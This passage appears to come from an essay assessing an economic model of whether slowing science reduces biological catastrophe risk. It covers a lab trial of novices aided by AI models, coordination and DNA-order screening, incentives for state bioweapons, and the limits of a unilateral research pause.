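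The result is weak evidence about the danger in Clancy's model. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A trained biologist might gain more from the same AI models, since an expert can recognise a wrong answer. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a participant who succeeded was still far from being able to make a weapon. The trial does suggest that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025, even with help from AI models.

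### What the model leaves out

Clancy's model has no variable for coordination. Coordination enters only through the forecasts, and Williams notes that participants had to make their own assumptions about future policy. One forecaster might give a low estimate because viruses are hard to engineer, and another because they expect governments to control the necessary equipment. The model treats these estimates the same way, though in the second case the danger would return if governments relaxed their controls.

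Clancy's added risk corresponds to a rise in the whole product d(1 − c) in the first section's illustrative formula, which is the risk left after coordination has prevented what it can. If better coordination halved the experts' estimates, a pause would make sense only if the future were worth more than about 230 years of present welfare, instead of 95. A funder could pursue this improvement directly, for example by paying for better screening of DNA orders.

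Clancy recommends something close to this. He would treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies, just as governments can promote economic growth and also subsidise clean energy. He makes an exception for unusually dangerous fields, such as research that makes viruses more harmful. His advice assumes that funders can identify those fields, but von Neumann doubted they could do so for long.

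Clancy's model is also mainly about individuals and small groups. Many tournament participants thought biological weapons had little value for states, because nobody can aim a contagious disease. Some pointed out that a state might overcome this by making its own population immune. Faster biology could make that easier, and a rival that feared such a weapon might start a programme of its own, as the Soviet Union did. The model doesn't include such responses to other people's discoveries.

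Finally, no single funder or country can decide whether the whole world goes a year without science. A country that slowed its research alone, like an AI company that paused alone, would lose the benefits of that research but delay the danger by much less than a year.
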